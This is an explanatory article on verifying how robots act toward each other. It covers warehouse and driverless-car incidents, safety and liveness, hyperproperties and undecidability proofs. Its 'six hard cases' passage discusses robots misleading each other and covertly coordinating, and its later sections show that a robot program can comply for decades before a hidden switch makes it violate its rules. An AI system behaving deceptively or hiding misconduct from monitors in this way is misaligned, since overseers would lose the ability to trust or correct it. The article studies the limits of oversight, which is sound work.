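# Verifying how robots act toward one another: what an observer can and cannot check

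## Robots, their programs and the observers who check them

Robot verification is the part of computer science that tries to establish, before or while a robot works, that it will behave as its makers, its users or the law require. Much of this work concerns a single robot and its surroundings. But those surroundings increasingly include other robots, so it also matters what robots do to each other, such as whether one blocks another's way or sends it somewhere dangerous. An observer, which may be a person or a device, can check this conduct by reading the robots' programs, testing the robots or watching them work. All three methods have limits, some due to the resources they require and others established by mathematical proof.

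On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out in a warehouse at Erith, in south-east London, where robots collect groceries for the online supermarket Ocado. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid they run on. About 800 staff left the building, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), and around 100 firefighters needed more than thirteen hours to bring the fire under control. The fire injured nobody and damaged less than 1% of the grid, but the company estimated in Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) that it had lost around 300,000 orders, worth about £35 million in revenue, and that the fire would cost it about £10 million after insurance.

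A central system closely controlled these robots. Three months before the fire, CNN (2021) described 3,000 of them crossing the grid of Ocado's south-east London warehouse at 13 feet per second, passing within five millimetres of each other on routes the system had planned. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* adds that each robot needs clearance to move to a location, and that the control system communicates with it ten times a second. So no robot at Erith misdirected another. Ocado's statement gives no reason for the collision, so the fault may have been in the planned routes, in a robot or in the communication between the robot and the control system. The case supports the modest point that robots can do serious damage through their effect on one another, even when a central controller is supposed to keep them apart.

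Two milder incidents made the news in September 2026. The News International's *Nissan's factory robots got stuck in their own traffic jam* (2026) reports that software at a Nissan plant in Tennessee briefly sent two robots to the same spot at the same time. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several delivery robots in Chicago changed route simultaneously while leaving their station and clogged a sidewalk, which their operator blamed on a deployment error. Neither report mentions a defective robot. In both cases the problem arose from the robots' combined movements, and an inspector who examined the robots one at a time could easily have missed it.

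More trial runs would help an observer predict how a robot will act, but Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judge that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. They argue for formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does it. Such a proof requires a precise description of the robot.

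### A robot as a program that repeats a cycle

The description used from here on comes from two computer scientists, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. They reduce a robot to its chief control program. After some initial settings, this robot program repeats three steps for as long as the robot is on:

1. Sense: update the robot's data from its sensors, including any messages from other robots and the list of robots nearby.
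2. Plan: work out which actions are possible and choose among them. This part of the program holds a finite number of command blocks, one for each line of action, and a supervisory routine selects which of them to execute this time round.
3. Act: carry out the choice, whether that means turning a wheel or sending a message.

Every pass through the cycle must finish in finite time, since a robot stuck in its planning step would freeze. The robot repeats the cycle endlessly, unlike the programs of classical computing theory, which take an input, compute, and are meant to stop with an output.

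Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, are in the basement of a hospital. B arrives at a junction where the left corridor is clear and a technician is standing on a ladder in the right one. A is close enough to sense all this, and it can send B one of two instructions, "go left" or "go right". Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use almost the same example, with a moral dilemma at the junction. They use the term "targeting" for when one robot sends another an instruction meant to influence what it does. They judge the instruction itself, so in their view telling B to go right is wrong whatever B then does.

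A robot's state is what it holds in memory at a given moment. B's state might record that B is carrying lunch trays, that its battery is at 40% and that it had planned to turn right. A robot's situation is a finite description of what it senses around it, such as "junction; left clear; person three metres to the right". The distinction matters because a robot can act differently in the same situation if its state has changed. For example, if A's program counts deliveries and sends "go right" once the count passes one thousand, an observer who looked only at the corridor could not predict that message.

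Robots that run the same program are of the same sort. For example, New Electronics describes Ocado's robots as exactly the same, so that any robot can stand in for another. A and B may also be of the same sort, but they would still usually differ in state and situation, and so in what they do next.

A run is the unending sequence of inputs a robot receives and actions it takes. One run of A might begin like this:

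- A senses an empty junction and waits.
- A senses B at the junction and a person in the right corridor, and sends "go left".
- A senses that B has gone, and drives on.

If B had arrived a minute later, or the technician had chosen the other corridor, A's run would have been different. One program therefore has an enormous number of possible runs, and a requirement such as "A never sends 'go right' when there is a person in the right corridor" applies to all of them.

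### Three ways to check

An observer who reads a robot's program must judge, before the robot acts, what it could do in every possible run. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) gives a small example with a search robot. The requirement was that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. ("Believes" is a technical term for what the robot's reasoning program holds as true.) The program was checked by a model checker, which is a program that explores the states another program can reach. Each time the robot asked for sensor data, the checker had to allow for both a human in view and no human in view, and the requirement held throughout.

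That result covers all runs, which no number of test drives could do. But it depends on a model of the world, in this case one that contains either a human in view or nothing. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, point out that any model of a real environment is necessarily incomplete, and that the verdict holds only while the environment matches the model. If the model of the hospital basement allows a corridor to be only "clear" or "occupied by a person", a proof about A does not cover a corridor with a burst pipe.

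Testing the robot interactively requires no access to the program. The observer places A in a situation, notes what A does, and uses the result to choose the next situation. The observer sees only a finite number of finite stretches of behaviour, and must eventually stop testing and give a verdict that also covers runs nobody has tried. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, study what such testing can establish. A failed test proves that the robot misbehaves. Nine hundred flawless tests of the robot with the delivery counter at the junction are some evidence that it behaves well, but a robot that will misdirect B next week could pass them too.

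The remaining way is to watch a run with a monitor, a device that follows a single run as it unfolds, without choosing the inputs, and reports once the run has settled whether a property holds. It may never report anything. At the junction, a monitor can report a violation as soon as A tells B to "go right" towards the technician, but not before, which may leave too little time to stop B. It can never report that A will always comply, because the run never ends. Monitors suit safety properties (something bad never happens) better than liveness properties (something good eventually happens), because no finite stretch of a run can refute a liveness property.

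Observers can mix these methods. In the set-up that van Leeuwen and Wiedermann care about most, the observer knows the programs of both robots and also reads their live data, so it can see their state and situation. When A is about to send B an instruction, the observer must answer yes or no, in finite time, to whether this one instruction is acceptable. This is a much narrower question than whether A will always behave. A negative result about this observer is interesting because it is hard to imagine a better-informed one.

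### What "verifiable in principle" means

People who disagree about whether robot conduct is verifiable are sometimes answering different questions. Four of them need separating.

The property "A never sends 'go right' when there is a person in the right corridor" has a definite truth value once somebody has fixed what counts as a person and where the corridor ends. "A always treats B ethically" may not have one. If there are technicians in both corridors, two reasonable observers can disagree about the right instruction, and no procedure will settle the disagreement. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore make truth relative to an observer, who must hold a firm view in every case and may not rate the two options as equal. This assumption strongly favors verification, so their negative results do not depend on the vagueness of ethics.

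A property is decidable if one procedure can determine, for every robot under consideration, whether the robot has that property, always stopping with the right answer. For a single robot, this is trivially possible because the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. Decidability matters only for a whole class of robots, such as all those whose programs could be written in a given language. An undecidability result therefore never shows that a particular robot cannot be checked.

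A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" in every case where the property holds and never does so where it fails, though in those cases it may run forever. Violation can be confirmable even when compliance is not. Suppose the observer has A's program, and the program always does the same thing given the same inputs. Situations are finite descriptions, so the observer can list all finite sequences of inputs, shortest first, and simulate A on each. If A ever sends the forbidden instruction, it does so after finitely many cycles, so the search will find it, and violation is therefore confirmable. If A never sends it, the search runs forever without establishing that A complies. If compliance were also confirmable, the observer could run both procedures side by side until one of them output "yes", as one must, and the property would be decidable.

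A decision procedure can be correct in theory and still take too long to run. A robot with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A method that visits the states one by one would never finish in practice. Some methods avoid doing this, so a large number of states suggests that checking may be difficult but does not by itself prove that it is hopeless.

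### The halting problem

The halting problem, whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is the standard example of a question that no procedure can decide. Suppose there were a procedure H that, given the text of any program p and any input x, correctly returned "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it runs for ever. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H returns "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it stops only if H returned "no", meaning that D does not stop, and it runs for ever only if H returned "yes", meaning that D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

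An observer can still confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting. No general test can confirm that a program runs forever, because running that test side by side with the program would decide the halting problem. Similarly, an observer at the junction will eventually see a violation but may never be able to confirm compliance.

The halting problem is relevant to robots even though their programs are meant to run forever. A robot can carry out another computation in the background, a few steps per cycle, and make its behaviour towards other robots depend on whether that computation ever stops. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann base their impossibility theorem for robots with unlimited memory on this idea. The argument needs unlimited memory because a computation confined to n bits, with no new input, has at most 2ⁿ states. Within 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier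 state, in which case it will loop forever, so an observer with enough time can decide which. Their theorem for robots with bounded memory therefore doesn't use the halting problem itself, only the step from its proof in which a program runs the procedure meant to judge it and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

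## Kinds of property that robot interactions can have

The impossibility theorem for unlimited memory is about what van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call a robot property, a requirement on everything one robot does over all its runs, such as "A never sends anyone into an occupied corridor." The other impossibility theorem, for bounded memory, is about an interaction property, a requirement on what one robot does toward another in a particular encounter, such as "The instruction A is now sending B is acceptable." Whether that instruction is acceptable can depend on B's state and situation as well as on A's program.

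Many formal languages for groups of robots describe how the robots' variables change but leave the messages between them implicit, which makes interaction properties awkward to express. *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems* (Abd Alrahman and Piterman, 2021) extends linear temporal logic, a standard language for stating what always or eventually happens in a run, so that a formula can refer to a message and its intended receivers. A sender can pick its receivers by a condition, such as "every idle robot on this floor", so one message may be an act toward one robot or many.

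### When every robot complies and the group fails

An observer can also judge the behaviour of a whole group. Suppose A and B both follow the rule that a robot stays put until any other robot at the junction has left, and then crosses. If they arrive at the same moment from opposite sides, each senses the other and waits for it to leave, so neither ever moves.

Suppose robots A and B are both at a junction, and each waits for the other to leave. Each robot meets the requirement "never cross while another robot is at the junction". Each also meets "cross once the other robots have left", because the other robot never leaves. But the group fails the requirement that some robot eventually gets through. If B broke the first rule and crossed, both robots would reach their destinations, so a robot can enable the group to meet its requirement by violating its own. The usual fix is a tie-break, such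 as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first. An inspector must then also check that no two robots share a serial number, which can't be done by examining only one robot.

Something close to this happened on 6 December 2025, when three driverless Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), two cars appeared to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the company confirmed a minor, low-speed contact during a multi-point turn. The third car seems to have behaved cautiously and added to the blockage, but because of the contact this was not a pure case of mutual yielding. Two weeks later, a power cut knocked out the city's traffic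 lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Stopping at a dead signal is careful behaviour for a single car, but many cars doing it at once disrupted traffic across the city.

De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2018) note in *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* that developers commonly program the individual robot and expect the group's behaviour to arise from the interaction. This makes group failures easy to miss. Simulation often cannot cover every order in which the robots might act, so a rare and damaging sequence can go unnoticed until the robots are in use.

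### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes precise the informal distinction between "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens". It defines a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A robot or group has the property if all its runs are in that set. For a group, each run records all the robots together.

Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i steps, and αβ for a finite stretch α followed by an unending continuation β.

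- P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch α has some β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied later, whatever has happened so far. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety include first-come-first-served and freedom from deadlock, and their examples of liveness include termination and the guarantee that every request is eventually served.

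The continuations in these definitions include every conceivable sequence, even those that no robot's program would produce. So however long the two robots have been stuck at the junction, the record of their run does not refute "B eventually gets through", because B drives off in some conceivable continuations. An observer who has read both programs can work out from them that B never will.

Freedom from deadlock is a safety property. It is violated as soon as each robot is waiting for the other, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. To recognise a deadlock, an observer needs a record of what each robot is waiting for, which a video of two stationary robots does not provide. Robots can also block each other without deadlock. If two robots keep stepping aside in the same direction, neither is waiting for the other, so they violate only the liveness requirement that they eventually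 get past each other.

Engineers can often turn a liveness property into a safety property by adding a deadline. "B gets through within sixty seconds" is a safety property because an observer can tell after sixty seconds whether it was violated. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and a robot that needs seventy seconds to let a stretcher pass would violate this one.

### Splitting a requirement in two

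Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of runs is nonetheless the intersection of one of each. Take "B gets through the junction and never collides", and call it P. If B waits forever without touching anything, it violates P, but no finite stretch of the run shows this, so P is not a safety property. After a collision no continuation can satisfy P, so it is not a liveness property either. The theorem splits it as follows:

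1. Find the smallest safety property that contains P, and call it S. A finite stretch rules out P exactly when it contains a collision, because after any collision-free stretch B could still go through unharmed. So S is "B never collides".
2. Collect the runs that are in S but not in P. These are the runs in which B never collides and never gets through.
3. Let L be all the other runs, in which B either gets through or collides at some point.

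The runs in both S and L make up P, in which B gets through and never collides. L is a liveness property because any finite stretch of a run can continue so that B gets through. L admits runs with collisions, but S excludes them. The simpler property "B eventually gets through" would work equally well in place of L.

The same three steps work for any P, provided that L is always a liveness property. To see that it is, suppose some finite stretch α had no continuation in L. Then every run beginning with α would be in S but outside P. Removing those runs from S would leave a smaller set that still contains P. This set would also be a safety property, because the opening α is enough to identify each removed run. But S is the smallest safety property containing P, so no such α exists.

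The split is useful because the two kinds of property need different proofs. To prove "B never collides", an engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, such as "at most one robot holds the permit for the junction". To prove "B gets through", the engineer looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of robots ahead of B in the queue.

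Separating safety from liveness can also reveal that a requirement on one robot depends on another. Under Alpern and Schneider's strict reading of "until", the safety part of "A waits until B has left" is that A does not move before B leaves. The liveness part is that B eventually leaves, which A may be unable to bring about.

A list of liveness requirements may be refutable as a whole even if no finite stretch of a run could refute any single item on it. For example, "A eventually parks in bay 1 and stays there forever" is a liveness property, and so is the same sentence about bay 2. No run satisfies both, so the pair has failed before A moves. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two possible states.

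### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose robot A sometimes carries morphine, and the hospital does not want robot B, which belongs to a contractor, to find out when. A's messages to B must not reveal whether A is carrying morphine. If A's program sends "wait" at the junction when A is carrying morphine and "go left" when it is not, the messages leak this information.

No single run shows the leak. A program that always sends "wait" reveals nothing, and neither does one that always sends "go left". The first can produce the run in which A has morphine and sends "wait", and the second can produce the run in which A has no morphine and sends "go left". These are the only two runs of the leaking program, so any list of permitted runs that lets both harmless programs pass lets the leaking program pass too. The requirement therefore cannot be expressed as a set of permitted runs, and the definitions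 of safety and liveness above do not apply to it.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of the permitted sets. For the morphine case, a permitted set is one in which any two runs with the same non-secret inputs also contain the same messages to B. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes a requirement of this kind as

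∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → **G** (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the non-secret input, o is the output an observer can see, and **G** means "at every step from now on". If the two runs start with the same non-secret input, their visible outputs must match at every step.

Secrecy is the standard application, but much of what robots do to one another is also defined by comparing runs. "A obstructed B" means that B would have got through sooner if A had acted differently. A recording can show A in the way and B arriving late, but not whether B would have been late anyway. Whether A helped B, or whether A's warning made any difference, also depends on a comparison with runs in which A did something else. *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (Wang, Nalluri and Pajic, 2019) applies such comparisons to one robot's plans: a path is shortest only relative to the other paths, and a plan is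 robust only if the disturbed versions of it also reach the goal. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) extends them to several agents, including a race in which three agents must arrive in a set order.

Averaging over runs can also turn an ordinary property into a hyperproperty. "In each run, A answers B's requests within a second on average" is a requirement on single runs. Clarkson and Schneider point out that "Over all runs, A answers within a second on average" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

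They also describe a risk in updating a robot's program. Narrowing a program's options is normally safe, because if all its runs were acceptable, any selection of them is too. This doesn't always hold for hyperproperties. Suppose A may send "wait" or "go left" at random, whether or not it is carrying morphine. An engineer who then restricts A to "wait" with morphine and "go left" without it has added no new run, but A's messages now reveal whether it is carrying morphine.

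Two finite recordings can prove a violation of the requirement in the formula if they show the same non-secret input but different messages. Other hyperproperties require that certain runs exist. For example, generalized noninterference, a version of secrecy, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything public in the other. It is violated when no such third run exists. No number of recordings can prove that a run is impossible, so the observer needs the program or a model of it.

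### What a robot or an onlooker can infer

A knowledge property concerns what a robot or onlooker can work out. In the technical sense, B knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible run that fits what B has sensed so far. Because this depends on which other runs were possible, an observer cannot tell from a single run whether B knows the fact, just as it cannot tell from a single run whether there is a leak.

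*On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one robot and two observers. The robot moves through regions joined by bridges and by red and blue checkpoints, and some regions have no radio signal. A central station detects bridge crossings and red checkpoints, and sends the robot a message only when it is certain that the robot has a signal. An intruder detects bridge crossings and blue checkpoints, and can intercept the message only if it is certain that the station is certain of this.

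The shortest route to a region with a signal is a single bridge. The station and the intruder both detect the crossing, so the station becomes certain where the robot is, and the intruder can tell that it has. The safer route passes a red checkpoint, a blue one, a bridge and another red one. The station detects red, bridge, red, which is enough to make it certain. The intruder detects only blue, bridge. It would detect the same sequence if the robot had passed blue, red and a bridge, but the station would then have detected red, bridge and remained unsure. The intruder therefore can't tell whether the station knows where the robot is.

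The sensors register that the robot has crossed a bridge but not which one. If the starting region had a second bridge, leading somewhere without a signal, the first route would no longer make the station certain. The second bridge would change which other runs were possible, even though the robot's actual run would be the same.

Messages between robots fit the same framework. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, view communication as an act that changes what the members of a system know. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that practical distributed systems cannot attain common knowledge, so a rule that A and B may move only once it is common knowledge that the corridor is clear could keep them both still forever. Halpern and Moses also propose weaker versions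 of common knowledge, many of which practical systems can attain.

### "Ethical", "legal" and other matters of judgement

The property "A's instructions to B are ethical" must be defined before it can be assigned to any of these types. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann treat a robot ethics as a system of rules that assigns to each situation in an allowed set the actions people are likely to accept as correct. In their view, asking whether a robot always acts ethically makes sense only once the question has a formal domain and is stated in finite terms. Defining the property therefore means specifying which situations count, which sensed facts matter, what the verdict is in each case, and which observer's verdict counts.

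The choice of rule also determines the type of property. If a hospital decides that it is unethical to instruct a robot to enter a corridor with a person in it, the requirement never to give such an instruction is a safety property. A requirement that A eventually warn B of any spill on its route is a liveness property. A requirement that A treat both contractors' robots alike is a hyperproperty, because it means A must act the same in two runs that differ only in who owns B. All three requirements could reasonably be called "ethical", but an observer would need different evidence for each.

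Reducing an ethical question to a checkable rule mainly leaves out whatever made the question ethical. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's example of a well-designed rule is that a vehicle facing a trolley problem, a forced choice between harms, should always give preference to its passengers' survival. They compare such a rule to the rules of chess. An observer can check whether a vehicle follows the rule, but not whether the rule is right. A robot can also break a clear rule, just as a chess player can make an illegal move. Such rules also leave out exceptions. The hospital's rule about people would let A send B into a corridor where a guide dog is lying, which a human porter would have the sense not to do.

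Legal properties are also hard to check because laws often refer to mental states. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give the example of incitement, where a message urging another robot to commit an illegal act is usually itself illegal. But many legal systems define incitement partly by what the speaker intended. An observer checking for it therefore needs someone to decide what in A's program counts as intention, perhaps an entry in its plan that lists the unlawful act as a step. Under that definition, a robot with no such entry would not count as inciting anyone, even if its messages reliably led to unlawful acts.

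### Six hard cases

A collision is the simplest of the six. A recording can prove that the pair committed a violation, but identifying the robot at fault requires a further rule, such as one about right of way. Deadlock is also a safety property, as long as the record includes what each robot is waiting for.

Robot A can mislead robot B by contradicting its own data or by saying something true but incomplete. If A's sensors register a person in the right corridor and A tells B that the corridor is clear, an observer can detect the problem from the message and A's data alone. By contrast, "The left corridor is clear" may be accurate but leave out the locked door at the end. Whether that misleads B depends on what B infers, so an observer has to check which possibilities B's program rules out when the message arrives. If the actual situation is among them, the message has misled B. Such an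 inference isn't knowledge in the technical sense, because a false proposition can't be known.

A promise is an example of what Alpern and Schneider call a leads-to property, meaning that whenever one kind of event occurs, another kind eventually follows. If A tells B "I will clear the corridor" and names no time, no finite part of the run can show that A has broken its promise, because A could still clear the corridor later. Promises with a deadline and promises to refrain from something are safety properties. The observer in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model receives the robots' programs and current data but no separate history, so it cannot take account of a promise that neither robot has stored in memory.

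Covert coordination is the hardest case to prove. Suppose robot A pauses twice at a door whenever the storeroom is unlocked, and robot B then goes to the storeroom. Each pause and each visit looks innocent on its own. Cui and colleagues list cooperation without explicit communication among the uses of their framework, and it can be desirable between teammates. To detect it where it is forbidden, an observer has to compare runs in which only A's private information differs and check whether B's behavior changes with it. Everything B can sense for itself must stay the same across those runs, because otherwise B may have noticed that the storeroom was open without any signal from A.

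| Example | What the observer judges | Type of property | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The pair or group | Safety | A finite stretch of one run that ends in contact |
| Deadlock | The group | Safety | One moment at which the robots' states show each waiting for another |
| Endless sidestepping | The group | Liveness | No finite stretch; an argument from the programs that nobody will ever pass |
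| False message | One act of A toward B | Safety | The message and A's sensor data at that moment |
| True but misleading message | One act of A toward B | Knowledge | The message, and proof that B's program then rules out the actual situation |
| Incitement to an unlawful act | One act of A toward B | Observer-relative; safety once the rule is fixed | The message, B's situation, the rule and whatever stands for A's intention; B need not obey |
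| Broken promise, no deadline | A's conduct toward B over a run | Liveness | No finite stretch; an argument from A's program that it will never deliver |
| Broken promise with a deadline, or to refrain | A's conduct toward B over a run | Safety | The promise, and the missed deadline or the forbidden act |
| Covert coordination | The group | Hyperproperty, often also knowledge | Several runs that differ only in A's private information, with B's conduct changing to match |

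## Judging a robot with unlimited memory from its program

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. "Outputs only prime numbers" is one example. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some ordinary programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every such program whether it has the property. Even an observer with a robot's complete program and unlimited time to study it therefore has no general method for checking such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contrasts semantic properties with structural ones such as "has at most 100 states", which an observer can decide by counting.

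The proof shows that a procedure for deciding the property, Q, could also decide the halting problem. Suppose that a program that runs forever without any output lacks Q. (If such a program has Q, the same argument works for "not Q".) Let G be a program that has Q. For any Turing machine T, the standard mathematical model of a program with unlimited memory, we can write a new program that simulates T and then, if T halts, does whatever G does. If T halts, the new program computes the same thing as G and so has Q. If T never halts, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks Q. Deciding whether the new program has Q would therefore decide whether T halts.

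This construction does not produce a valid robot program, because a robot program must finish every cycle and act. The new program does nothing else while it simulates T, so if T never halts, the robot freezes in its first cycle. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that robot programs are interactive and that engineers usually can't combine them as freely as ordinary programs. A version of Rice's theorem for robots therefore needs its own proof.

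### A trolley dilemma that depends on the halting problem

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) had already used the halting problem to argue that a robot cannot always act morally. They work through four versions of the trolley problem. In one, both options are bad, so there is no right choice. In two others, there is a right choice, but the agent can't recognise it, either because another person may change their mind or because the agent lacks a relevant fact.

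In the last version, an engineer with a criminal past delivers new control software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must detain the engineer if any input would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and must otherwise let the engineer go. Everything is deterministic, the robot has all the information, and exactly one choice is right, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find it.

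The difficulty remains even when the software is guaranteed to finish within c·n + c steps on any input of n bits, for some constant c. Given any program B and an input y for it, we can write software that simulates the first n steps of B on y when it receives an n-bit input. If B halts within those steps, the software executes the dangerous instruction. Otherwise it stops harmlessly. Every run finishes within the limit, but a dangerous input exists exactly when B eventually halts on y.

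In this story the robot judges another machine's program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call this problem "somewhat special". In their own theorem the robot is the one being judged, and the theorem covers a very wide range of requirements.

Englert and colleagues recommend requiring makers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. Undecidability does not prevent this, because checking a supplied proof is routine. No algorithm can decide for every program, without such help, whether it meets its specification.

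### A robot that changes its conduct if a machine halts

The theorem from 2021 applies to every "non-trivial robot property", which van Leeuwen and Wiedermann define by way of a change to a robot's program. They start from a structured program, meaning one in which each line of action consists of some optional computation followed by a separate action section, and in which the "act" part of the cycle faithfully carries out whatever the action section specifies. A property P is non-trivial if there are a robot, a structured program ρ for it, and replacements for ρ's action sections and act part, such that:

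- when the robot runs ρ, its actions always satisfy P;
- if the replacements take over between two cycles while the robot is running, the program remains valid and continues without interruption, but the robot's actions no longer satisfy P in all situations, and the situations in which they fail have a non-zero probability of occurring.

The replacements change what the robot does but not what it senses or how it reasons. In the hospital basement, P might be "A never sends B into an occupied corridor". Under both ρ and the replacement, A senses the technician in the right corridor, but it sends "go left" under ρ and "go right" under the replacement. The proof works only if the violation follows no matter how late the replacements take over.

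The theorem is that if P is non-trivial, no algorithm can tell, for every robot with potentially unlimited memory, whether the robot's actions always satisfy P. The proof follows.

1. Suppose there is such an algorithm. Take the program ρ and the replacements that the definition provides.
2. Number all Turing machines, and let Mₓ be machine number x running with its own number x as input. Let K be the set of all x for which Mₓ halts. No algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x is in K.
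3. For each x, write a robot program τₓ. It starts with a switch in the "good" position and a record of Mₓ's starting configuration, which is everything needed to continue the computation later.
4. In every cycle, τₓ senses and reasons just as ρ does. While the switch is on "good", it also acts as ρ does, and then advances the simulation of Mₓ by 100 steps and stores the new configuration. If Mₓ has halted, it moves the switch to "bad".
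5. Once the switch is on "bad", τₓ uses the replacement actions, and it never switches back.
6. τₓ is a valid robot program, because 100 steps of simulation take finite time and so every cycle finishes.
7. If Mₓ never halts, the robot behaves like ρ forever and always satisfies P. If Mₓ halts, the replacements take over after finitely many cycles, and the robot no longer always satisfies P. The robot therefore complies exactly when x is not in K.
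8. Applying the supposed algorithm to τₓ would reveal whether x is in K. No algorithm can do this for every x, so the supposed algorithm does not exist.

Any fixed number of steps would work in place of 100, as long as the robot keeps working while it simulates. This avoids the freeze that made the classical construction fail. Requiring all robots to have structured programs would not help the observer either, because τₓ is structured.

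A's conduct may not change for decades. If A completes ten cycles per second, it simulates 1,000 steps of Mₓ per second, so if Mₓ halts after a trillion steps, A's conduct will change after about 32 years. A could therefore spend its whole working life directing B faultlessly even though its program does not comply.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as an open problem, with no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Certifying a robot that runs this search would require proving the conjecture.

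A robot that searched instead for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would have posed the same problem in 1990. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, so an inspector can now certify the same robot. This is consistent with the undecidability theorem, which rules out only a single algorithm that is right about every robot.

An inspector could refuse every program that contains such a switch. The theorem allows this, but the policy would also exclude the harmless robot with the Fermat search. The inspector could not make an exception for every program whose "bad" branch never runs, because Englert and colleagues proved that whether a given piece of code ever runs is undecidable.

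### Behaviour as a set of runs

The 2021 definition is awkward because it depends on how a program is divided into sections. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen replaced it a year later with one that refers only to behaviour. In each cycle, a robot receives one of finitely many inputs and produces one of finitely many outputs, including doing nothing. The number of instructions per cycle has a fixed upper limit. A robot's behaviour is the set of all runs it can produce, and a property P is a set of permitted runs, as it is for Alpern and Schneider. P is now non-trivial if, as in Rice's theorem, at least one robot satisfies it and at least one does not.

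The proof relies on idle robots, which can compute but never act outwardly. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that programmers can combine an idle robot with any other robot in two ways. The combined robot either idles until some internal computation finishes and then starts work, or works until the computation finishes and then idles forever.

They also require P to be regular, which involves two conditions:

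- If a run violates P, it still violates P after any finite period of idling is added at the start.
- If a run consisting entirely of idling violates P, it still violates P after any finite period of activity is added at the start.

The theorem is that a regular property P is decidable only if it is trivial. A trivial property is easy to decide because the answer is the same for every robot. All idle robots behave identically, so either all of them satisfy P or none do.

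Suppose a robot that idles forever satisfies P, as it would if P were "never send anyone into an occupied corridor". Since P is non-trivial, some robot N violates it. For any Turing machine, we can build a robot that idles while it simulates the machine running on the machine's own number, and that starts behaving like N if the machine halts. If the machine never halts, the robot idles forever and satisfies P. If the machine halts, the robot can commit one of N's violations after idling, and by the first condition this is still a violation.

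Now suppose idle robots violate P, as they would if P were "answer every request". Some robot M satisfies P. A second robot can be built that behaves like M while it simulates the machine, and that goes idle if the machine halts. If the machine never halts, this robot always behaves like M, so it satisfies P. If the machine halts, the robot can then ignore requests forever, and by the second condition its earlier compliance does not cancel the violation.

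In both cases the robot complies exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm for deciding P would decide the halting problem. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the argument also gives the stronger result that compliance with such a property is not even confirmable.

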